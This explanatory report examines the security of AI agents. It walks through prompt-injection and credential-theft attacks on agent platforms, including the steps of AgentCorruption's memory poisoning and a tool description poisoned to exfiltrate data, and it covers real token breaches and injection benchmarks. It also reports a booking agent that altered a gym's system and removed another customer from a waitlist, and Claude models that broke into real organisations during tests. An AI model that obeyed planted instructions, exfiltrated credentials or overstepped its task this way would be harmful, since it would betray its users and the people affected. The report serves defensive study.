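A similar experiment on Amazon's software went better for the defender. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a demonstration application in which a supervising agent manages three others that forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and shift demand away from peak hours. The researchers found out which agents were present, sent them instructions through the application and got them to comply. Amazon then suggested turning on its service's built-in filter for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that the filter stopped every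 attack. That is a good result for a control that customers can switch on themselves, but the test covered only attacks the researchers had already built, and an attacker who knew about the filter would try other wording.

### A forged click and a poisoned tool description

Some attacks on agents need no planted text. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets the Claude model read and act in websites where the user is logged in. In July 2026, Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Claude for Chrome starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click came from a person, so another extension could forge the click with six lines of code.

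The flaw is that the request isn't authenticated. Browsers already mark whether a click came from a person or a script, so a developer can fix this with ordinary engineering, unlike prompt injection. The attacker must first get an extension onto the victim's computer. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity in the default settings and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because the extension then reads the data without the user seeing anything. Human approval therefore gave some protection, but users could turn it off for convenience.

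Constantin counts four teams that compromised AI agents in about ten days that July, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory. An agent's memory is text that its software saves from one conversation and adds to the context of later ones. Instructions planted in an email affect the agent when it reads the email, but instructions saved in memory can affect every later conversation, including those with other people if they share that memory.

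Attackers can also hide lasting instructions in tool descriptions, which sit in the model's context from the start. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes an attack on a finance chief's assistant, which uses both Salesforce data and a tool for running code. The company has linked the assistant's gateway to an MCP server (the standard kind of connector) that the attacker controls. In the description of one of the server's tools, the attacker instructs the model to call that tool at the end of every interaction and pass it the user's request and the assistant's reply. The tool sends both to the attacker's storage.

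This call could pass an access check because the company itself connected the server. The useful time to check is when someone decides which servers to connect, and the checks have to continue afterwards in case a server's owner changes a description.

### Credentials that any program on the machine could read

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the platform behind the finance assistant, is a service for running AI agents. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released a preview in July 2025. Over the next fifteen months, several security firms examined the same part of the service, and their findings build on one another.

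Each AgentCore agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates it from other software. To use other AWS services, the agent takes on a role, which in AWS is an identity with a set of permissions. A metadata service inside the machine supplies temporary credentials for that role to any program on the machine that sends a correctly formed request. AWS has long used this arrangement for ordinary cloud servers, and it saves developers from having to store a password in their code. But it means trusting a program because of where it is running, a practice zero trust was meant to end.

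Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* first examined the code interpreter, a tool in which agents can run code they have written. A company can give a code interpreter its own role, for example to let it open files in storage. The researcher found that anyone with permission to run code in the interpreter could also use that role by submitting code directly, without involving an agent. This might let an employee open files that they couldn't open under their own account.

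On many AWS services, a company can control who may use a sensitive resource by attaching a rule to it, but AgentCore did not support such rules. A company could instead write a rule for its whole organisation, but a typical developer has no authority to do that. AWS also logged the use of code interpreters only if the customer turned on an extra form of logging and paid to store the logs.

AWS's documentation described the interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external network access", but Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports how a researcher extracted credentials from it. He noticed that sandboxed code could still open files in AWS storage. It needed the role's credentials to do that, so they had to be somewhere inside the sandbox. A simple text filter blocked the obvious way of requesting them, but he got around it easily. He then used the credentials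 on his own computer to reach AWS services that the sandboxed code couldn't.

AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving these roles suitable permissions. However, it published a new documentation page explaining the risk.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* extended the finding from code interpreters to the three other kinds of AgentCore resource that work the same way: the environment where agents run, a ready-made version of that environment, and a browser that agents can control. BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, found that one permission was enough to read an existing agent's credentials, because it lets its holder run commands on the agent's machine with full administrator rights. The model never receives these commands, so neither its training nor filters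 on its input or output can stop the attack.

That permission comes with any policy that grants everything in AgentCore, including AWS's ready-made full-access policy. AWS recommends withholding it from anyone who doesn't need to run commands. An attacker who can also create agents and assign roles to them doesn't need a suitable agent to exist already, because they can create one with any eligible role.

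BeyondTrust suggests applying least privilege to code interpreters and browsers by creating them without a role if they don't need AWS services. There are then no credentials to steal. Agents must have a role, so a company can only narrow that role's permissions.

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two more conventional bugs that BeyondTrust also found. AWS supplies developers with code that installs extra software packages in a code interpreter. A specially written package name could make this code run an attacker's command. The name might come from a user or from untrusted content that an agent had processed, so planted text could start the attack. The attack could steal credentials only if the company used a vulnerable version, let an outsider influence the package name and had given the interpreter a role. AWS fixed the bug, BeyondTrust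 got around the fix, and AWS fixed it again. AWS issued severity scores for both bugs and told customers to update. Neither bug broke the virtual machine's isolation.

### Agent God Mode

An attacker with stolen credentials can do only what the role behind them permits. In November 2025 Unit 42 reported to AWS that the AgentCore starter toolkit, a program that sets up a new agent with a few commands, gave agents' roles far too many permissions. Each role's permissions covered resources of the same type across the whole AWS account, although the toolkit could have limited them to the agent's own resources. Unit 42 named the result "Agent God Mode".

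The researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over one agent, and worked out how far that attacker could go:

- The role could download the software package of any other agent, or of unrelated programs stored in the same place. These packages contain source code and sometimes internal files.
- It could read and change the memory of any other agent, provided the attacker knew the memory's identifier. The identifier was hard to guess, but the researchers found it in a downloaded package.
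- It could run code in any code interpreter in the account. Since interpreters have their own roles, an attacker could look for one with more permissions than the agent had.
- It could start any other agent, so an agent built for harmless work could call one with access to sensitive data.

The long identifier shows that secrecy is a fragile barrier. Every agent had permission to open every other agent's memory and needed only the right identifier, which another of its permissions let it obtain.

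AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing, but had not changed the roles themselves as of Unit 42's report. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* adds that AWS customers are now advised to replace the starter toolkit with a newer command-line tool, and that companies that missed the warning may still be running live agents with the old roles.

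Nobody should use the default role in production, but it can end up there when a developer builds a working prototype and the company releases it to customers. The product keeps working, so nothing reminds anyone to replace the role. A role that was too narrow would have caused an error that someone had to fix.

### AgentCorruption

Unit 42 had not specified how an attacker would take over the first agent. Zenity Labs published a way to do this, AgentCorruption, on 8 October 2026. The attacker only needed to be able to chat with one public agent, such as a customer-support chatbot.

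*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own credentials from the metadata service and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack also worked with a tool for running system commands. This was direct prompt injection, since the researchers typed the instructions themselves. Zenity blamed the platform rather than the tools, arguing that any tool able to send outgoing traffic could reach the credentials.

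The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers could continue from their own computer without prompting the agent again. The default role covered AgentCore resources throughout the AWS region (a group of data centres in one area). With it, the researchers could list the other agents in the same account and region, download their source code, call agents meant only for internal use, and read users' private conversations. They could also collect stored keys for outside services connected to the agents, which could give an attacker access to systems beyond AWS.

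Finally, they wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory. Before each answer, an affected agent would fetch a page that the attackers controlled and follow any instructions on it. The stolen credentials would expire within hours, but the instructions in memory would remain, and employees would keep talking to what looked like their usual company assistant.

The attack chain began with a chat message, but prompt injection does not account for every step.

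| Step | What made it possible | Did it depend on injection? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends out its credentials | The model obeyed the message, and the metadata service answered the agent's tool | Yes, though BeyondTrust could get credentials with a direct command |
| The attacker uses them on another computer | AWS accepted the credentials from outside the platform | No |
| The attacker downloads other agents' code | The default role covered every agent's software package | No |
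| The attacker reads conversations and stored keys | The default role covered other agents' data | No |
| The attacker takes lasting control of other agents | The default role allowed changes to their memory, and the models obeyed the text placed there | Yes, for its effect on later conversations |

Cornelißen notes that if the public agent had held a narrow role, the same prompt injection through chat would still have exposed its credentials, but the damage would have been limited to that agent. If the model had refused the request, an attacker who found another way in could still have used the default role's broad permissions.

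AgentCorruption is rather good evidence for zero trust, because ordinary least privilege would have contained most of the attack without anyone solving prompt injection. A public support chatbot does not need to read the conversations of every other agent in the company, whereas the procurement agent needed the permission that the attacker misused. Least privilege would not have protected the chatbot's own customers, because the chatbot does need access to their conversations.

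The problem extends beyond Amazon. In July 2026, researchers reported that one compromised agent on Google's AI platform could take over every other agent in the same project. They said an attacker could start with a single edit permission (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*).

### Amazon's position

AWS does not regard AgentCorruption as a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that an AWS spokesperson called Zenity's findings "expected and documented behavior". That matches AWS's earlier answer to Sonrai. In AWS's view, it secures the platform, and customers decide what their roles may do.

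This argument has some merit. Cloud companies have divided responsibility this way for years, customers could always write a narrower role, and AWS warned against using the toolkit's roles in production. An agent that can make web requests and run commands can reach whatever its machine can reach, so a developer who gives those tools to a public chatbot is making a risky choice.

AWS nevertheless changed both things that Zenity complained about. Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. On 14 February, AWS moved AgentCore to a stricter version of the metadata service, which makes a program obtain a session token before it can ask for credentials. A simple web-request tool often can't complete that step. In April, AWS closed Zenity's first report as merely "informative". The default role was unchanged when Zenity checked on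 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had narrowed it so that it no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read their private conversations or fetch keys from AWS's central store of secrets.

The February change made the attack harder but did not remove the credentials. In tests logged in May 2026, BeyondTrust still read them through the stricter service by running commands that completed the extra step. BeyondTrust ran these commands as an attacker with permission to do so, not through a hijacked model, but a model with a tool for running commands could in principle send the same ones. The narrower role is the more important fix because it limits what an attacker gains however they get the credentials.

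It also weakens AWS's argument, because if AWS could take those permissions out of the default, most agents presumably never needed them. For at least seven months after Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS, customers who accepted the default got a role that AWS's security team said did not follow least privilege. Companies that deployed agents in that period should check their existing roles, because a safer default for new agents doesn't necessarily change them.

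### How much a working attack proves

There is strong evidence that most of these attack paths existed, because the vendors either fixed their products or agreed that they behaved as described. Microsoft and Salesforce issued fixes. ServiceNow and AWS agreed that the behaviour occurred but disputed whether it was a flaw.

It is much harder to tell how often the path is open in real companies. Zenity Labs attacked an agent it had built itself, with a tool suited to the attack. Unit 42 began with an agent already under the attacker's control, and BeyondTrust with an attacker who already held a particular permission. Each assumption is reasonable for testing one part of a system, but a real attacker needs every part of the attack to work. None of these findings includes a count of companies with a public agent, a suitable tool and the old default role. A successful demonstration also doesn't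 show how many attempts it took.

The companies that found these flaws, including Aim, Noma, AppOmni, Sonrai, BeyondTrust and Palo Alto Networks, all sell security products. Unit 42's article on God Mode lists Palo Alto products that offer protection, and Zenity sells security software for AgentCore itself, including a feature that detects indirect prompt injection in real time. These commercial interests don't make the technical findings wrong, and security firms are the organisations most likely to pay people to look for flaws. But they do affect which findings reach the public. Firms use names like "God Mode" to attract attention, and they gain little from announcing that they attacked a product and failed, so few failures are published. Unit 42's report that Amazon's filter stopped all of its attacks is a welcome exception.

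No one has reported criminals using AgentCorruption, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026). That is mildly reassuring, but less so than it would usually be, because AWS did not log the use of code interpreters by default. Sonrai Security also found that when someone uses an interpreter's stolen credentials, the logs attribute the actions to the interpreter. A company could therefore have been attacked this way and have nothing in its records that looks like an attack.

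## Breaches of real organisations

Attackers have used an AI agent's access to steal data from companies. In August 2025 someone took the OAuth tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors, and used them to copy customer records from many businesses. Anyone who holds a working token can query the database directly, without going through the agent, so the attacker did not need prompt injection.

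### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers connected Drift to their Salesforce customer databases, and Drift held tokens that gave it access to them.

The break-in started months before the thefts. The Record reported that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded files, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems, then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. When CyberScoop covered these findings, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the Amazon environment, or why the tokens were there.

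From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to enter companies' Salesforce accounts, count the records and export them in bulk (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attacker then searched the copies for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues, who work on threat intelligence at Google, think these credentials were the main aim.

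Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough to end the attacker's access. When an OAuth access token expires, an application can often use a refresh token to get a new access token without asking anyone to log in again. The Hacker News reports that the attacker took both kinds of token. The access lasted until 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

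Nobody has published a firm count of the victims. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Austin Larsen said Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The figures may differ partly because the two companies were counting different things, since an attacker can hold a company's token without getting anything out of it. Salesloft first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

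Those email tokens offer a little evidence in favour of least privilege. Each gave the attacker access only to an account that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not to anyone else's mail at the same company, while the Salesforce tokens gave access to far more.

### What Cloudflare lost

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its breach, accurate to the second.

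The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next two days the attacker retrieved some support-case data, counted customers and users, and studied how Cloudflare's support staff handled cases. After nearly 48 hours of no activity, the attacker counted the support cases on 16 August. The next day the attacker logged in from a different internet address, exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the logs that remained.

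The stolen support cases contained customers' contact details and whatever they had typed when asking for help. Cloudflare doesn't ask for passwords or keys in these cases, but people paste them in anyway. The company searched the stolen text and found 104 API tokens, which let a program act in a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use. The attacker did not get any attachments or reach Cloudflare's own services.

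Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August, eleven days after the first login and six days after the main export. Salesloft had already cut the connection on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't yet know that this was related to its own account.

An alarm triggered by the final export would have left about three minutes to act, so the system would have had to block the export automatically. But the attacker had already been accessing the system on and off for more than four days and had retrieved data in bulk. Cloudflare now advises companies to watch for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar locations.

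It also advises them to give outside applications fewer permissions, which seems the more basic lesson. A chat tool for website visitors may need to open a support case, but it probably doesn't need to export every case.

### Why the token failed at Okta

Okta, which sells login and identity software, was another Drift customer. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attacker tried to use a stolen Drift token to access one of Okta's Salesforce accounts. The attempt failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from a list of approved internet addresses, and the attacker's address wasn't on it.

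Other companies could also have restricted Drift's access by IP address. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Salesforce lets customers restrict a connected application this way, and that the addresses Drift connects from were available before the attack. Setting this up does take work, because Okta had to put all its employees on a private network with fixed outgoing addresses so that the same rule could cover people as well as programs. Okta also complains that many cloud vendors don't offer address restrictions.

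Okta's address check is compatible with zero trust, one of whose seven tenets is that network location earns no trust, because a request also needed a valid token. The company describes this as zero-trust thinking for machines, which means assuming that somebody will steal the token and making sure that it works only in a known context.

The comparison with Cloudflare is about as strong as evidence from real incidents can be, because the same attacker used the same kind of token against the same Salesforce product. The attacker stole Cloudflare's support cases, while Okta reports losing nothing. Okta also found the failed attempts in its logs, which is better evidence that its defences worked than the absence of missing data alone.

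This is still only one success, and the company that reported it sells products for restricting tokens. Okta and Cloudflare may have differed in other important ways, such as how much each let Drift read. The attacker also had hundreds of other companies to try and little reason to spend time on Okta. A more determined attacker might have sent the requests from inside Drift's own systems, where the tokens came from, and an address list could well have let those through.

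In a second theft, which began in late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships, and used them against Salesforce accounts. Okta was a Gainsight customer and again escaped, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears. Okta doesn't report any attempt against its own account this time, so the attackers may never have tried.

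Okta also recommends binding a token to the program that received it. In one such scheme, DPoP, the program uses a secret key to prove it is the token's rightful holder. A thief who has only the token can't provide that proof. This protection works only if the thief can't reach the key, though, and the Drift attacker was already inside Drift's systems.

Neither control would stop a hijacked agent, because its requests come from its usual address with the right proof. The Okta case is good evidence that zero trust can block the use of a stolen token, but it doesn't show whether zero trust can stop an agent from misusing its own.

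### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole digital currency worth about $6.34 billion from the exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, suggested that the attackers had compromised an engineer's laptop, reached an internal service from there and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. The company had found no sign that anyone had stolen the private keys to its wallets.

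A fuller account followed in early November. An engineer had downloaded a malicious technical test during a fake recruitment process, according to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026). The attackers moved from one developer's device to another until they reached a service that authorises wallet transactions. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) adds that they used a tampered developer tool. Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

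Somewhere along this route, the attackers took advantage of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Descriptions of its role vary:

- EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) has internal AI tools helping the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the wallets.
- Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) has them using one such tool to reach the wallet systems themselves.
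- Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, gives the tool equal billing with the fake interview.

Makhana Mornings cautions that Binance's report doesn't establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The other steps probably needed no AI, since thieves used fake job offers and tampered software long before AI agents existed.

The tool still matters because an internal assistant that can reach many systems is valuable to anyone who can give it instructions, much as an administrator's laptop is.

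These descriptions leave unclear how the attackers gave the tool its commands. They may have used an engineer's logged-in session, in which case the tool carried out commands that appeared to come from its rightful user, and this was a case of stolen access. If they planted text for the tool to read, this would be a very expensive case of prompt injection. A company that wants to learn from Binance needs to know which it was, because requiring a fresh login might stop the first kind of attack but would do little about the second.

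The attackers didn't need the wallet keys because they could submit requests through a service already authorised to make withdrawals. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy. The withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital. An hourly withdrawal limit that the service couldn't override would probably have saved more money than any restriction on the AI tool.

Binance said about $2.85 billion in assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, though Makhana Mornings points out that freezing money doesn't return it. The company's account was still preliminary, with an investigation and an independent review to come.

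### The test on Anthropic's business systems

In late October 2026, several outlets reported that AI agents had hacked Anthropic. The agents belonged to a security company carrying out a test. Nobody had hijacked an agent inside Anthropic.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) identifies the company as Cathedral, a startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral ran the test under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws and report them. Its agents got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

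Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems, but disputed how serious this was. It said Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The 12-hour figure therefore seems to leave out the part of the test that failed. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

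The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the rules. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's terms or accurately disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum. Each has something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

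Neither company has named the software or its flaws, so the control that failed can be identified only roughly. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the request of The Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found major problems and that Anthropic had managed its outside software suppliers poorly, although he called this a hard problem for companies in general. Anthropic turned off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

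Anthropic says Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That is what a zero-trust design should achieve when one application fails. But Cathedral says it was holding back, so the test doesn't show how far a real thief could have gone.

### Harm with no attacker

An agent can also do damage while carrying out a user's request. In August 2026, ASD (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had changed an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The user wanted a place in a class but had not explicitly approved that way of getting one.

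The agency calls this an example of specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically meets the goal but conflicts with the user's intent. The human approval it recommends might have worked at the gym, but the approver would have been the person who gained from the action. A more dependable control would be for the booking system to check whose booking each request affects and stop one customer's account from changing another customer's place, whether a person or an agent sent the request.

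The second example had bigger consequences, though it came from tests of hacking ability rather than office work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during such tests (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026).

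*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes three incidents involving AI models. One model got into a live production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access.

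These models were instructed to attack, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent will go beyond its assigned task. They do illustrate the danger of writing a limit into the prompt without enforcing it anywhere else. Blocking outgoing connections from the test network would have kept the attacks inside it, whether or not the models identified their surroundings correctly.

The intrusions dated back to April, and two of the three organisations hadn't noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Anthropic hadn't noticed them either. It started reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

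### Whether criminals use planted instructions

There is little public evidence that criminals use indirect prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for it, which is a reason to expect attacks but does not show that they have used the tools to steal. Of the thefts described here, the Drift theft clearly did not depend on planted text, and the evidence does not establish whether the Binance theft did.

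Perhaps many criminals have little reason to plant instructions for AI agents while stolen tokens work so well. The Drift attacker broke into one supplier and could then run the same program against hundreds of companies, without having to predict how a model would respond. Someone who plants instructions has to get them to an agent with useful access, and the agent may not follow them.

Victims may also be failing to recognise prompt injection that is already happening, because their logs show only permitted requests, as in the invoice example. If thieves instead simply prefer tokens, prompt injection should become more common as companies restrict tokens. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, so the lack of confirmed thefts by prompt injection should give companies little comfort.

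### What the public record leaves out

The table compares the cases. Its last column is a judgement made in hindsight, which is easier than choosing the right control beforehand.

| Case | First entry | Access abused | Detection and delay | Control that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, August 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account, the earliest known step | Drift's token for Salesforce | Suppliers told Cloudflare 11 days after the first login | Address limits and narrower permissions |
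| Okta, August 2025 | The same break-in at Salesloft | A Drift token, which Salesforce refused | Okta checked its logs after hearing of the theft; delay not given | Address limits, already in place |
| Binance, October 2026 | Engineers' computers, through a fake job test and tampered software | Developer devices, an internal AI tool and a withdrawal service | Intruders had months of access; withdrawals lasted nearly four hours | A separate machine for outside code and an independent cap on withdrawals |
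| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 (a test) | Third-party business software | That software's access to company data | Monitoring flagged part of it; Anthropic cut access the same day | Tighter control of outside software; exact flaw undisclosed |
| Gym bookings, August 2026 | None; a customer's own assistant | The ability to alter other people's bookings | A news report; delay unknown | A check on whose booking each request affects |
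| Claude's test intrusions, from April 2026 | Test environments connected to the internet | Internet access that the tests should not have had | Anthropic found them about three months later | A block on outgoing connections |

Cloudflare, Okta and Anthropic's testers found the problem, or started looking for it, because of news from someone else. That suggests many smaller cases never come to light. A supplier that loses tokens for hundreds of customers has to tell them, and some of those customers will publish what happened. If a single company's agent sends one contract to the wrong address, there may be nobody outside to alert the company, and the company may not want to disclose the mistake.

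The causes are uncertain too, partly because most accounts come from the organisations involved. Cloudflare's is unusually frank and detailed, but Salesloft's left out how the attacker got in, which is what other suppliers would most like to know. Early accounts can also be wrong about the scale, and Larsen and colleagues had to widen the scope of theirs two days after publishing it.

The biggest gap in the evidence is failed attacks, which are rarely reported. Okta's account of a refused token is an exception. Suppose that 50 of Drift's customers, including Okta, had restricted their tokens by IP address. The control would be excellent if the attacker tried all 50 and got into none, but close to useless in practice if the other 49 had drawn up their lists of allowed addresses too loosely and lost data anyway. Okta's account would be the same in either case, so it doesn't show how well the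 control works across customers.

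## Tests of how often agents obey planted instructions

Benchmarks can show how often planted instructions work, because the testers run every attack themselves and count the failures too.

To test the invoice agent, testers might give it a legitimate task, such as comparing this month's invoices with purchase orders. They plant text in one invoice and give an imaginary attacker the goal of changing a supplier's bank account. When the agent finishes, a short program checks whether the account number in the supplier database has changed. The testers repeat this with other tasks, texts and goals to get an attack success rate.

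Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind in *AgentDojo* (2024). It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, set in a simulated office suite, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the planted text sits where an outsider's text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Code then checks the state of the simulated accounts, so the result doesn't depend on another language model's judgment.

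An agent can also pass such a test simply because it can't carry out the planted instructions. AgentDojo therefore gives it the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to see whether it can do the task at all. An agent that does nothing would pass too, so testers usually also report how many legitimate tasks the agent completed.

AgentDojo's original attacks are now a poor test of whether a defence can stop new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the original attacks against two simple defences, one that marks the trusted text with special symbols and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate was as low as 1%. The developers of Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had reported a rate of 2%. When Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks suited to the same tasks and defences, the rate rose above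 95% in all three cases.

Other tests have become outdated in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two earlier injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which the agent must revise its plan and some third-party instructions are helpful. Including helpful instructions makes the test fairer, because an agent that ignores all third-party instructions is safe but not very useful. For example, a supplier may legitimately ask for a reference number on a payment.

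### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* (November 2026) is the most relevant recent test for business software. It adds attacks to GDPval, a set of tasks modelled on professional office work. The attacks are based on ones PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) and changing systems without permission.

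Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. Including Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the lowest rate, would bring the average down to 33.4%.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
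| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Newer versions are usually safer, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse than Kimi K3. The margins of error for the best models overlap, so the test doesn't establish that Gemini 4 Carbon is safer than Gemini 4 Argon, or that GPT-6 Astra is safer than Claude Fable 5.2.

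PromptArmor's results are labeled "k=5", which most likely means that it ran each test case five times. All 22 published rates are multiples of 1/210, which fits 42 cases run five times each, with every run counted separately. The rates also fit 210 cases in which an attack counted as successful if any of five tries worked. The chance of success in a single try would then be lower than the published rate. If there were 42 cases, the margins of error are probably too narrow, because they are about what 210 independent runs would give, and five runs of the same case tend to turn out alike.

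All the models ran at medium effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. A company that uses another setting may get better or worse results, and the test doesn't show which.

PromptArmor sells services for judging the security risks of AI products, so high attack success rates are good for its business. It promotes the benchmark as having the highest success rates on leading models. Attacks chosen because they work will succeed more often than the average hostile email. But a capable attacker would choose them the same way, so I would read the rates as an estimate for skilled attackers rather than for everyday hostile email.

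*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) found still higher failure rates in eight models acting as enterprise agents. Every leading model failed in most of the 147 scenarios. The benchmark counts a scenario as failed if any of three runs fails, which by itself raises the rate.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's figures are far lower than PromptArmor's. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. In FrontierBreach, the success rates against the same two models were 33.3% and 7.6%.

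OpenAI's tests show about an eighteenfold improvement, and PromptArmor's show about a fourfold one. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. OpenAI tests its models with an attacking model called GPT-Red and also trains them on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test attacks resemble ones the models have trained on. PromptArmor's attacks did not come from GPT-Red, and neither would a real attacker's. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the chance that a company will suffer a breach.

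Anthropic's results vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts to make it obey planted instructions in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Buyers therefore can't look up one attack success rate for a model, and a company whose agent reads mail can take little reassurance from a good coding score.

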